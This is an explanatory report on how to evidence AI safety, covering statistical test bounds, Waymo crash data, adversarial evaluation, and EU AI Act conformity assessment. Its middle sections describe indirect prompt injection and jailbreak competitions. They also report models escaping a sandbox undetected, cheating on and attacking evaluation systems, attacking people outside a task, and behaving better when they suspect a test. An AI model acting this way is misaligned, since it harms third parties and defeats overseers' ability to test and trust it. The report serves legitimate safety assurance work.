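The 275 million miles is the zero-failure bound, 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. The distance in the last row also gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, and the same fleet would take about 500 years to drive it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars' safety by test-driving them before release.

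Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, has since driven almost the distance in the first row. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Most of those miles came from a public service, so Waymo gathered the evidence after release, as Kalra and Paddock had thought it could not be gathered earlier.

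Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator, regardless of fault. It compares them with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Because about 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. On that basis, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82 percent fewer. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent.

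*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, used a different method. The researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Across 50 million Waymo miles up to the end of 2024, they found 68 percent fewer such crashes and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. Their judgements are subjective and the study still relies on Waymo's mileage data, but the close agreement on injuries makes it unlikely that Waymo's correction produced the result.

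The comparison group is everyone who drives in those areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Doing better than that group is an improvement on present conditions, but an alert, sober driver would be a harder standard. Empty cars also reduce Waymo's injury count. Teoh and colleagues found nobody inside 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the crashes they counted. But empty cars cannot explain the whole difference, because airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, were also 82 percent lower in Waymo's figures.

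The 275 million miles would have to include no deaths, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo does not publish deaths separately because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. It combines them with serious injuries, and its rate for the combined category is 95 percent below the human rate, with about three crashes compared with an expected 58. That is encouraging, but deaths may not fall as much as serious injuries.

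The IIHS data show that a record without fatal crashes can be weak evidence of safety. Human drivers in the study areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles. Waymo had none over that distance, but human drivers would also have none about a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have about six, and Waymo would need to have no more than one to show with 95 percent confidence that it did better.

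With numbers this small, a single event can change the answer. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died when a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The death came after the period Waymo's figures cover, but Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, so an analysis of deaths would have to include a case like this.

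### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that every trial is independent. Suppose the electricity company's 30,000 test plans are variations on 300 network layouts, and the adviser's mistakes depend almost entirely on the layout. The company then has closer to 300 independent trials, and can claim only that fewer than 1 percent of plans are bad. Testing a car by repeating the same route to the airport has the same weakness.

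The trials must also match the operational profile. If 1 percent of real requests involve an unusual layout that the tests leave out, and the adviser gets one in ten of those wrong, its true error rate is at least 1 in 1,000, but the 30,000 clean trials would not reveal this. If the tests included the layout at its real frequency, about 300 of the 30,000 trials would use it, and the adviser would almost certainly fail at least one. Waymo's comparison likewise doesn't cover freeways or cities with much snow, so its 82 percent figure can't be assumed to apply there.

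Updates are a problem because the bound applies to one fixed system. If the company retrains the adviser every three months, each version handles only 2,500 live plans. Even if none are bad, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1 in 830, twelve times the limit. Waymo combines the miles of all its software versions because separate versions would have too few crashes to analyse. The combined figure is good evidence about the service over several years but weaker evidence about the latest version. Waymo says it approves each release through a separate safety process, and its safety case has to justify that approval. The human benchmark also changes. American road deaths fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

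Finally, someone has to notice the failures. If the engineers reviewing the test plans recognise only half of the bad ones, 30,000 apparently clean trials support an error rate of 1 in 5,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, and the company needs twice as many trials to support the lower rate. A plan might leave the network one fault away from an overload, and nobody would know unless that fault happened. A crash is easier to detect, but Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time.

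### Using earlier evidence

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that Kalra and Paddock considered only the miles driven, when no company starts testing in complete ignorance. Its author and colleagues reworked the problem to ask how much driving adds to what a developer could already claim. The answer depends heavily on how strong that earlier claim was.

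Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine earlier evidence with test results. It normally requires a probability for every possible error rate, which nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only some of this information and uses the least favourable assumption consistent with it. Suppose the way the adviser was built makes the company 90 percent sure that the adviser's error rate is no more than 1 in 100,000. The least favourable assumption is then a 90 percent chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 and a 10 percent chance that it is just over the limit of 1 in 10,000.

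The odds that the adviser is good enough therefore start at 9 to 1. Every clean trial improves them slightly, because the better adviser is more likely to pass. After n clean trials, the odds are 9 × e^(0.00009n) to 1. They reach 19 to 1, which is a 95 percent probability, after about 8,300 trials. If the company starts only 50 percent sure, it needs about 32,700 clean trials, which is more than the ordinary calculation requires. If it starts 10 percent sure, it needs about 57,000.

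The reduction in testing therefore comes entirely from the initial confidence, which someone has to justify. That is hard for a learned component because it has no detailed specification. An assessor should be suspicious of a claim of 90 percent confidence that appears only after the company has worked out how many trials it can run.

### Testing in simulation

Simulation makes it practical to run many trials, including ones too dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the sequence, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results provide useful evidence about deaths that road mileage cannot yet provide, but because they concern past crashes between human drivers, they cannot reveal new kinds of crash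 that the software might cause.

A simulator can also be wrong in ways that more runs will not uncover. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the electricity company's simulator omits some feature of the real network, and that the omission would hide one bad plan in every 100 plans. That possibility alone adds an expected 1 bad plan in 10,000, which is the adviser's whole allowance. The company can reduce this uncertainty only by comparing the simulator with the real network.

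### Independent layers and shared causes

Protective layers let engineers support a strong safety claim with several weaker ones. In the control room, the limit of one overload every 1,000 years means that at most one plan in ten million can be bad and pass both checks. Testing the whole system for that rate would take 30 million trials. Testing the parts separately would take far fewer if nothing failed: about 30,000 trials for the adviser, 300 bad plans for the simulation, which is allowed to miss one in 100, and 30 bad plans for the engineer, who is allowed to miss one in ten.

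The saving depends on multiplying the three probabilities, which is valid only if the simulation is as good at catching bad plans the engineer misses as it is at catching bad plans in general. A shared cause, such as an error in the breaker database, makes that assumption false. The table shows what happens if such a cause produces a small share of the bad plans and neither check can detect those plans.

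| Share of bad plans with a shared cause | Bad plans that pass both checks | Average time between overloads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years |
| 0.1 percent | 1 in 500 | 500 years |
| 1 percent | 1 in 91 | 91 years |
| 10 percent | 1 in 10 | 10 years |

Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty in a common design for critical software, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours, provided the versions fail independently. Without independence, the chance of failure in any hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 percent.

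Separate teams make the same mistakes. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program each processed a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and other researchers later confirmed the finding. Those programs were fairly unreliable, with about seven failures in every 10,000 inputs, so the experiment does not show how often much more reliable programs would fail together. AI models trained on the same records could easily share errors too, so using one to check another may add less protection than it appears to.

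Testing can seldom show whether layers are independent. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, a century of testing would probably still not reveal a joint failure.

Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes in the design. If 1 percent of bad plans come from wrong breaker positions, a simulation ten times better would lengthen the average time between overloads only from 91 years to 99. Cutting that share to 0.1 percent by checking the recorded positions independently would lengthen it to 500 years.

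## How adversarial evaluation differs from conventional safety testing

Conventional safety testing deals with accidents, such as wrong breaker positions getting into a control-room database by mistake. The tester draws cases from the operational profile and estimates how often the system fails. But someone could also put the wrong positions there on purpose, so adversarial evaluation tests whether a motivated searcher can find a failure at all, however rare it is in ordinary use.

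Suppose one combination of entries on a work request makes the switching adviser produce a dangerous plan, and that combination turns up by chance once in a billion requests. At 10,000 requests a year, the company would wait 100,000 years on average to see it, so the combination barely affects the failure rate. But a contractor who discovers it can submit it as soon and as often as they like.

The two methods also support different conclusions. One successful attack disproves a claim that nobody can break the system, but a failed search shows only that those testers found nothing with the access and time they had. Most useful claims are weaker, such as "an outsider with two weeks and $10,000 is unlikely to succeed". One lucky success would not necessarily disprove such a claim, but the claim must specify the attacker and the budget before anyone can test it.

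### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent |
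| 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent | 63 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 5 percent | 39 percent | 99 percent |
| 8.5 percent | 59 percent | over 99 percent | over 99 percent |

The last two rows use real success rates from a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each attempt was 17 times as likely to succeed against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a persistent attacker would probably break either model.

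Real attempts are seldom independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which raises their chances, while repeating a failed attack may achieve nothing. An average success rate can also hide large differences in skill. If the rate is 0.1 percent because one attacker in 1,000 has a method that always works, the other 999 gain nothing by persisting, and the skilled one needs only a single attempt. For the same reason, the zero-failure bound is weak evidence of security. After 3,000 failed attacks, a tester can be 95 percent confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than 0.1 percent of the time, but a better attacker will use a different kind.

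### From threat model to retest

An adversarial evaluation starts with a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what they want and what they can access. Dziemian and colleagues studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an agent will read while working for a user. Each of their 41 scenarios had an innocent task, a place where an attacker could plausibly insert text, and a harmful action the attacker wanted the agent to take. In one, the attacker tried to make an agent that was sorting email mark a message about a contract deadline as read. The attack usually also had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer, which is often all the user sees.

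Next, evaluators decide how much access to give attackers. Some get only the access any customer has, while others may inspect the model's weights and know how its safeguards work. In this competition, participants saw the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Few real attackers would know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. That is reasonable given how much participants knew, but a more skilled team with the same information might succeed more often.

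The budget covers people, time, computing and money. The competition ran for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. Money is perhaps the most useful measure, because an operator can compare it with what an attack would be worth. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research group FAR.AI, uses this measure to report a July test of whether attackers could get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards across a whole class of requests. The cost of finding one varied more than a hundredfold between models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found none below an estimated $14,000. That figure should reassure a water company about amateur attackers, but not about a foreign intelligence service.

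Adversarial testers try an attack, watch the response and adapt, often with software that generates variations. Dziemian and colleagues recorded 271,588 attempts in one competition, and 8,648 succeeded. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, which suggests that participants stopped because the competition ended, not because they had run out of attacks.

In most scenarios, a program graded the results by checking whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored how well the final answer concealed it. This grading shows whether an attack worked but not how bad the outcome would be, so a missed deadline and a back door in a company's software each count as one success. For infrastructure, the severity grades should come from the plant's hazard analysis.

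Finally, the developer fixes the weaknesses and the evaluators test again. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards against biological misuse. AISI reports that this work uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities and that its collaborations with developers have led to mitigations.

Repeating the old attack is the easy part of retesting a system after a fix. After Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, Anthropic added a filter that it said blocked that exploit in over 99 percent of cases, according to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses*. If 1 percent of attempts still got through, 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, unless the company noticed and closed the account. A proper retest therefore also needs a fresh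 search for attacks by people who know about the fix. Evaluators should also repeat the conventional tests, because a stricter filter may block legitimate work.

### What the report must disclose

A success rate depends heavily on which attempts the evaluators count. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 3.2 percent of all attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8 percent of those that participants chose to submit for judging. In a simulated test, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped from a weak sandbox, an environment meant to confine it, without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the counted runs. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, explains that this figure leaves out the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, the rate was about 16 percent. The 45 percent figure is better for judging what the model can do if it tries, and the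 16 percent figure is better for judging how often it escaped undetected in the test.

A report needs to state what the evaluators counted and left out, the exact model version, and which safeguards were on. AISI tested a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, so neither percentage describes the product that customers use. Readers also need the threat model, the attackers' access, skill and budget, the grading rule, and any changes the developer has made since. The attacks can stay private. Dziemian and colleagues gave the full data to the British and American government institutes, but published only 95 attacks on an open model, none of which had worked on a closed one.

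A report should also disclose what influence the developer had over it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) does this at the top of the page. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but removed nothing. The reviewers, from the evaluation organisation METR, say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and call their review "relatively lightweight", so readers can treat it as a check of the company's reasoning, but not as a new test of the model.

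### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures the most a model can do without safeguards. A developer needs this test to argue that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. If the developer relies on safeguards to prevent one, it needs a safeguard test, which measures how hard they are to bypass.

Capability testing also involves searching for the prompts, tools and supporting software that bring out a model's best performance. A low score may only mean that the evaluators used the model badly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, notes that in late 2024 the best supporting software raised success on a standard programming benchmark by almost 40 percent. The institute says its own results may underestimate what models can do.

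By then AISI had studied more than 30 systems, normally running each task ten times per model. The success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from just over 10 percent in early 2024 to about 50 percent. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. In AISI's studies with human participants, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with those who had only the internet. These figures cover models released up to October 2025, and the models of late 2026 are considerably stronger.

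Scores can also be too high, because models sometimes cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating attempts across its capability evaluations. It treats its counts as lower bounds, since the program that looks for cheating may miss some attempts. When AISI accidentally made one cyber task impossible to solve, the model being tested tried to break into the evaluation system.

AISI has found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it has tested, but some safeguards have improved a great deal. For certain kinds of malicious request, breaking one model took 40 times as much expert effort as breaking another released six months earlier. Across several generations of models, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly, though that is still not long. In 2026 the testers found one for GPT-5.5 within hours, and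 OpenAI added further detection systems to the next model, GPT-5.6. FAR.AI failed to break a version of GPT-5.6 cheaply, which suggests that the changes helped, though the two teams tested under different conditions.

The largest of these studies is *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers a month-long competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI with AISI's sponsorship. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their own rules in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed in every scenario. Attacks through material the agent read succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly into the chat. That difference matters to infrastructure operators because an agent that reads suppliers' emails or maintenance logs takes in text from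 people the operator does not control.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attack per scenario, models broke the rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios. These are the best attacks that about 2,000 people could find, so a newcomer would do worse, but anyone who obtained the collection could reuse it. More capable models were not reliably more robust in either competition, so an operator can't assume that upgrading to a newer model will solve the problem.

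### What a robustness proof guarantees

A formal robustness proof can sometimes show that no attack remains to be found, which searching for attacks cannot do. It establishes that a fixed network produces no forbidden output for any input in an exactly defined set. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University proved properties of this kind for prototype networks that advise drones on how to avoid collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 artificial neurons.

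Guarantees for larger networks usually have to be weaker. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee for an existing method called randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to a picture many times and takes the network's most common answer. If that answer is common enough, no sufficiently small change to the picture can overturn it. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they guaranteed the correct answer for 49 percent of test pictures against any change up to a fixed size. A change of that size, spread evenly over a picture, would alter each colour value by about a third of a step on a 255-step scale. Because the method relies on random samples, each guarantee has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong.

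Mathematical proofs of a model's robustness cover only small changes to its input, and an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign makes a far larger one. The proofs also depend on the inputs being accurate. A company might prove that a small controller never opens a valve when the pressure reading is within a certain range, but the proof would not help if someone had tampered with the pressure sensor. Nobody has a comparable proof for a frontier language model, because such models are vastly larger and there is no mathematical definition of a harmful answer.

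### How banks do it

Financial regulators already require adversarial testing of essential services. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires threat-led penetration testing at banks and other financial firms that authorities select, mainly for their importance and exposure to technology risk. Each selected firm must normally test the live systems behind its critical functions at least every three years.

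A small control team inside the bank organises the test and keeps it secret from the staff who defend the network. An outside intelligence provider studies who might attack this particular bank and how, and writes scenarios from its findings. The testers then attack for at least 12 weeks. If they get stuck at an early barrier, the control team can let them past it to test the next one, which makes up for some of the time a patient criminal would have. Afterwards the attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the bank draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses. The authority attests that the test met the rules, which does not mean that the bank is secure.

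Britain's CBEST scheme, launched by the Bank of England in 2014, follows much the same sequence and influenced the European framework on which DORA's rules draw. British supervisors ask important firms to take part, and no statute sets a fixed timetable. Each firm's results are confidential, but the Bank publishes common weaknesses without naming firms, so others can learn from them.

A power or water company could adopt most of this, with an AI system's data sources and permissions among the targets. It should be much more careful than a bank about testing live systems, because a chlorine release can't be reversed the way a bad payment usually can. Attacks on physical controls should therefore be tested on a realistic replica. Three years is also too long between tests for a model that changes every few months. It would be sensible to repeat the relevant part of the test whenever the model,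 its tools or its permissions change substantially.

### When the model recognises the test

Every test relies on the assumption that the system will behave in use as it did in the test. A pressure valve can't distinguish a test from real use, and a model trained only to plan switching probably can't either, but general-purpose models often can. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended.

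Suppose evaluators run such a model 30,000 times and see no bad behaviour. By the usual calculation, they can claim a rate below 1 in 10,000. But if suspecting a test makes the model behave well, only the 4 percent of runs without that suspicion show how it would otherwise behave. Those 1,200 runs support a bound of only 1 in 400. This calculation is pessimistic, because the model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and may also suspect a test in ordinary use. However, the evaluators would need evidence about how suspicion affects the model's behaviour before they could claim a rate below 1 in 10,000.

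Such evidence exists for some older models. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes experiments on OpenAI models trained to scheme less. Researchers edited the models' written reasoning to add or remove the idea that they were being tested. Removing the idea raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and adding it lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. The training had also made the models mention tests more often. Part of the large reduction in scheming that OpenAI and Apollo Research achieved may therefore come from models recognising the test.

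Evaluators can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Reading a model's internal calculations can reveal more. Anthropic used this method and found that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. This measure is narrower than AISI's 96 percent figure because it counts only awareness that affected what the model did. Assessors most need to know whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, and by how much. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of this.

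AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the test. Test results alone can't settle this if both causes would produce the same good behaviour.

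Bad behaviour in a test is still strong evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an AISI evaluation in which the model tried to attack real people outside its task. In simulated reruns, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but for invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour because a model thought it was in a simulation.

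Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internal workings, partly so that they can suppress a model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research carries out evaluations and would benefit from that access, but its argument is sound, because an evaluator who sees only a model's answers has no good way to detect awareness that the model does not express. Comparing test results with records of ordinary use would also help, if the records are good enough to show bad behaviour.

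### Putting both kinds of evidence in one safety case

The switching adviser's limit of one overload every 1,000 years applies to accidents. It relies partly on a simulation that catches 99 of every 100 bad plans the engineers miss. An attacker who can influence which plan the adviser produces would look for one that the simulation also misses, so the 99 percent catch rate offers little protection against them.

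The electricity company therefore needs a second branch in its safety case, which might claim that a contractor with a valid login and a month to try can't get a dangerous plan carried out. Adversarial evaluation is the right evidence for that claim. The company should not combine the two branches into a single failure rate, because it has no reliable figure for how often such a contractor will try, and attempts may increase once a weakness becomes known.

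Findings from each branch can still correct the other. If testers alter the breaker database, the company can no longer count on the limit of one overload every 1,000 years. It would have to check breaker positions against measured currents and have the testers attack that check too. If the testers find a network layout that confuses the adviser, the company can look up how often the layout occurs and add it to the conventional tests at that frequency. Near misses in ordinary work, in turn, give the testers good places to start.

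A successful attack that could kill someone should block approval, however low the accident rate, until the company has fixed the weakness or added a barrier that prevents the harm. A search that finds no such attack is evidence only about attackers with similar access and resources, and it goes out of date as AI makes attacks easier. If the company replaced the adviser with a general-purpose agent, it would also need to give less weight to the agent's good behaviour in tests. Its strongest evidence would then come from limits that do not depend on the agent's behaviour, such as giving it no means of operating a breaker.

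## Who tests, who writes the standards and who signs off

Under the EU AI Act, the electricity company itself would decide whether the safety case and test results for its switching adviser are good enough. A company that builds an AI system and puts it into service for its own use is the system's provider, and providers of safety components for critical infrastructure assess their own systems.

This assumes the adviser is a safety component. It probably is, because a bad plan could kill someone working on a line, though the limits of the definition are still unsettled.

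### From requirements to registration

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most are broad. For instance, the Act requires the adviser to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. The company has to choose one, such as its limit of one bad plan in 10,000, and be ready to defend it.

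The company then compiles a technical file on the adviser's purpose, design, training data, test results and known limits. A safety case would be a good core for this file, though the Act does not require one. The company also needs a quality management system, which means written procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring the adviser, and people accountable for following them.

The assessment has three steps, none of which requires a new test. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* reproduces them from the Act. First, the company checks that its quality system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines the technical file to judge whether the adviser meets them too. Finally, it confirms that its development process and monitoring plan for the adviser match the file.

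If the company is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for compliance, and keeps the declaration for ten years. It adds the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets the applicable law. It then registers the adviser at national level, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Most other high-risk uses on the Act's list are registered in an EU-wide database, so infrastructure AI will be harder for outsiders to look up.

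A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change that the provider planned for in the first assessment does not count as substantial. If the company described its quarterly retraining in that assessment, it could probably keep updating the adviser without reassessing it. Each set of test results would still apply only to the version the company had tested.

### Why the adviser would not be "certified"

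Legislators changed much of the Act in July 2026 but did not change this route. For points 2 to 8 of the eight-point list of high-risk uses, which include critical infrastructure (point 2), the amended Article 43 still prescribes internal control, which "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". The preamble to the amendments, on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, confirms that notified bodies currently have a role only for the listed biometric uses, such as face recognition.

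Calling the adviser "certified" would therefore be wrong, because under the Act notified bodies issue certificates, and none would have examined it. The company would have only its own declaration. Buyers can tell the difference because a notified body's identification number follows the CE mark when one has taken part. A declaration still carries some weight, because the authorities can demand the file, and a provider that breaches its duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. But nobody outside the company has to read the file before the control room starts using the adviser.

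The Act's emergency exception may subject operators to more outside scrutiny than the normal procedure does. A national authority can let an operator use a high-risk system before its assessment is finished, for example to protect key infrastructure, but only if the authority itself concludes that the system meets the requirements.

AI built into a regulated product is subject to that product's own law, which may require an outside assessment by a notified body. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, embedding high-risk AI in a product does not automatically trigger such an assessment if the product's law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead.

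Self-assessment makes practical sense because few outside bodies are qualified to assess AI and the provider knows its system best. But IEC 61508 calls for a separate organisation to check the most demanding functions, and the AI Act does not single out such functions within critical infrastructure. The Commission can extend outside assessment to AI systems in critical infrastructure. To do so, it would have to consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity and how well internal control is working, which it can't yet know because the duties do not apply until December 2027.

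### How a legal duty becomes a standard

Following a harmonised standard brings a presumption of compliance, so the people who write the standards largely decide what "appropriate" accuracy or adequate logging means in practice.

A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, does most of the standards work. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it requests a standard, the standards organisations develop it, and the Commission reviews the result before citing it in the Official Journal. During development, national bodies send experts to draft the text, put it out for public consultation and vote on it.

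Drafters turn a legal duty into requirements that an engineer can build to and an auditor can check. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to record relevant events automatically. For the switching adviser, the drafters have to decide whether to log every plan or only those an engineer rejects, and whether to include the network data behind each plan. Without that data, nobody could later tell whether a bad plan came from a faulty model or a wrongly recorded breaker position.

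The committee could not just adopt existing international standards, because many of them help an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the Act protects other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the final Act appeared in July 2024. The original deadline was April 2025, which left the drafters nine months to work from the final text. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

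Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). That shortage also affects who has influence, because experts' employers usually pay for their time, and the companies that the Act will regulate can afford to send more people than consumer groups or unions can. Consumer and union representatives do take part, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits the consumer organisation ANEC with contributing to that standard from the beginning. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman nevertheless asked the Commission to be more open about the process, according to its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

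### What the Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied. Its preamble attributes the postponement to late standards, late guidance and delays by member states in setting up supervisory authorities.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
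|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems on the list of uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI embedded in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay will have effects beyond its 16 months because older systems are largely exempt. A supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a control system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The law firm Cooley reads the rules the same way. Control equipment often stays in service for decades, so a supplier has a good reason to launch before December 2027 and then leave the design unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but systems for a private electricity company would have no such deadline.

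The table shows the progress of the main standards. It is based mostly on *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (July 2026), an update from Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body.

| Standard | Subject | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Consultation due to end on 30 July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Consultation due to end on 30 July |
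| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Consultation due to end on 20 August |
| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | Consultation due to end on 16 July |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Consultation finished; a new vote to follow |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission in July; consultation expected in September |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission in July; consultation expected in September |

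EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The European Parliament's researchers found that the other standards were still under development that month. EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17, on the provider's quality system, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in saying that it "changes everything". The electricity company could use it to show that it has sound procedures, but would still have no harmonised standard for showing that the adviser is accurate or that its risk management is adequate.

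### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Until the European standards are ready, a supplier may offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To earn one, a company sets policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its AI, and audits itself. An outside auditor then interviews staff and examines a sample of records. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year.

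The certificate covers a management system, not a product. Suppose one supplier's adviser produces one bad plan in every 100 and another's produces one in every 100,000. Both suppliers could hold valid certificates if they follow their procedures and keep the required records. Good procedures should make the first supplier more likely to notice its problem, but the auditor does not have to measure the error rate. The certificate may also cover only one office or service, so a buyer should check whether its scope includes the adviser.

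Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, separate management standards like this one from standards that specify how to test a system. For example, ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers measuring how well a model classifies, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers assessing the robustness of neural networks. A buyer who wants evidence about the adviser should ask for results from such tests.

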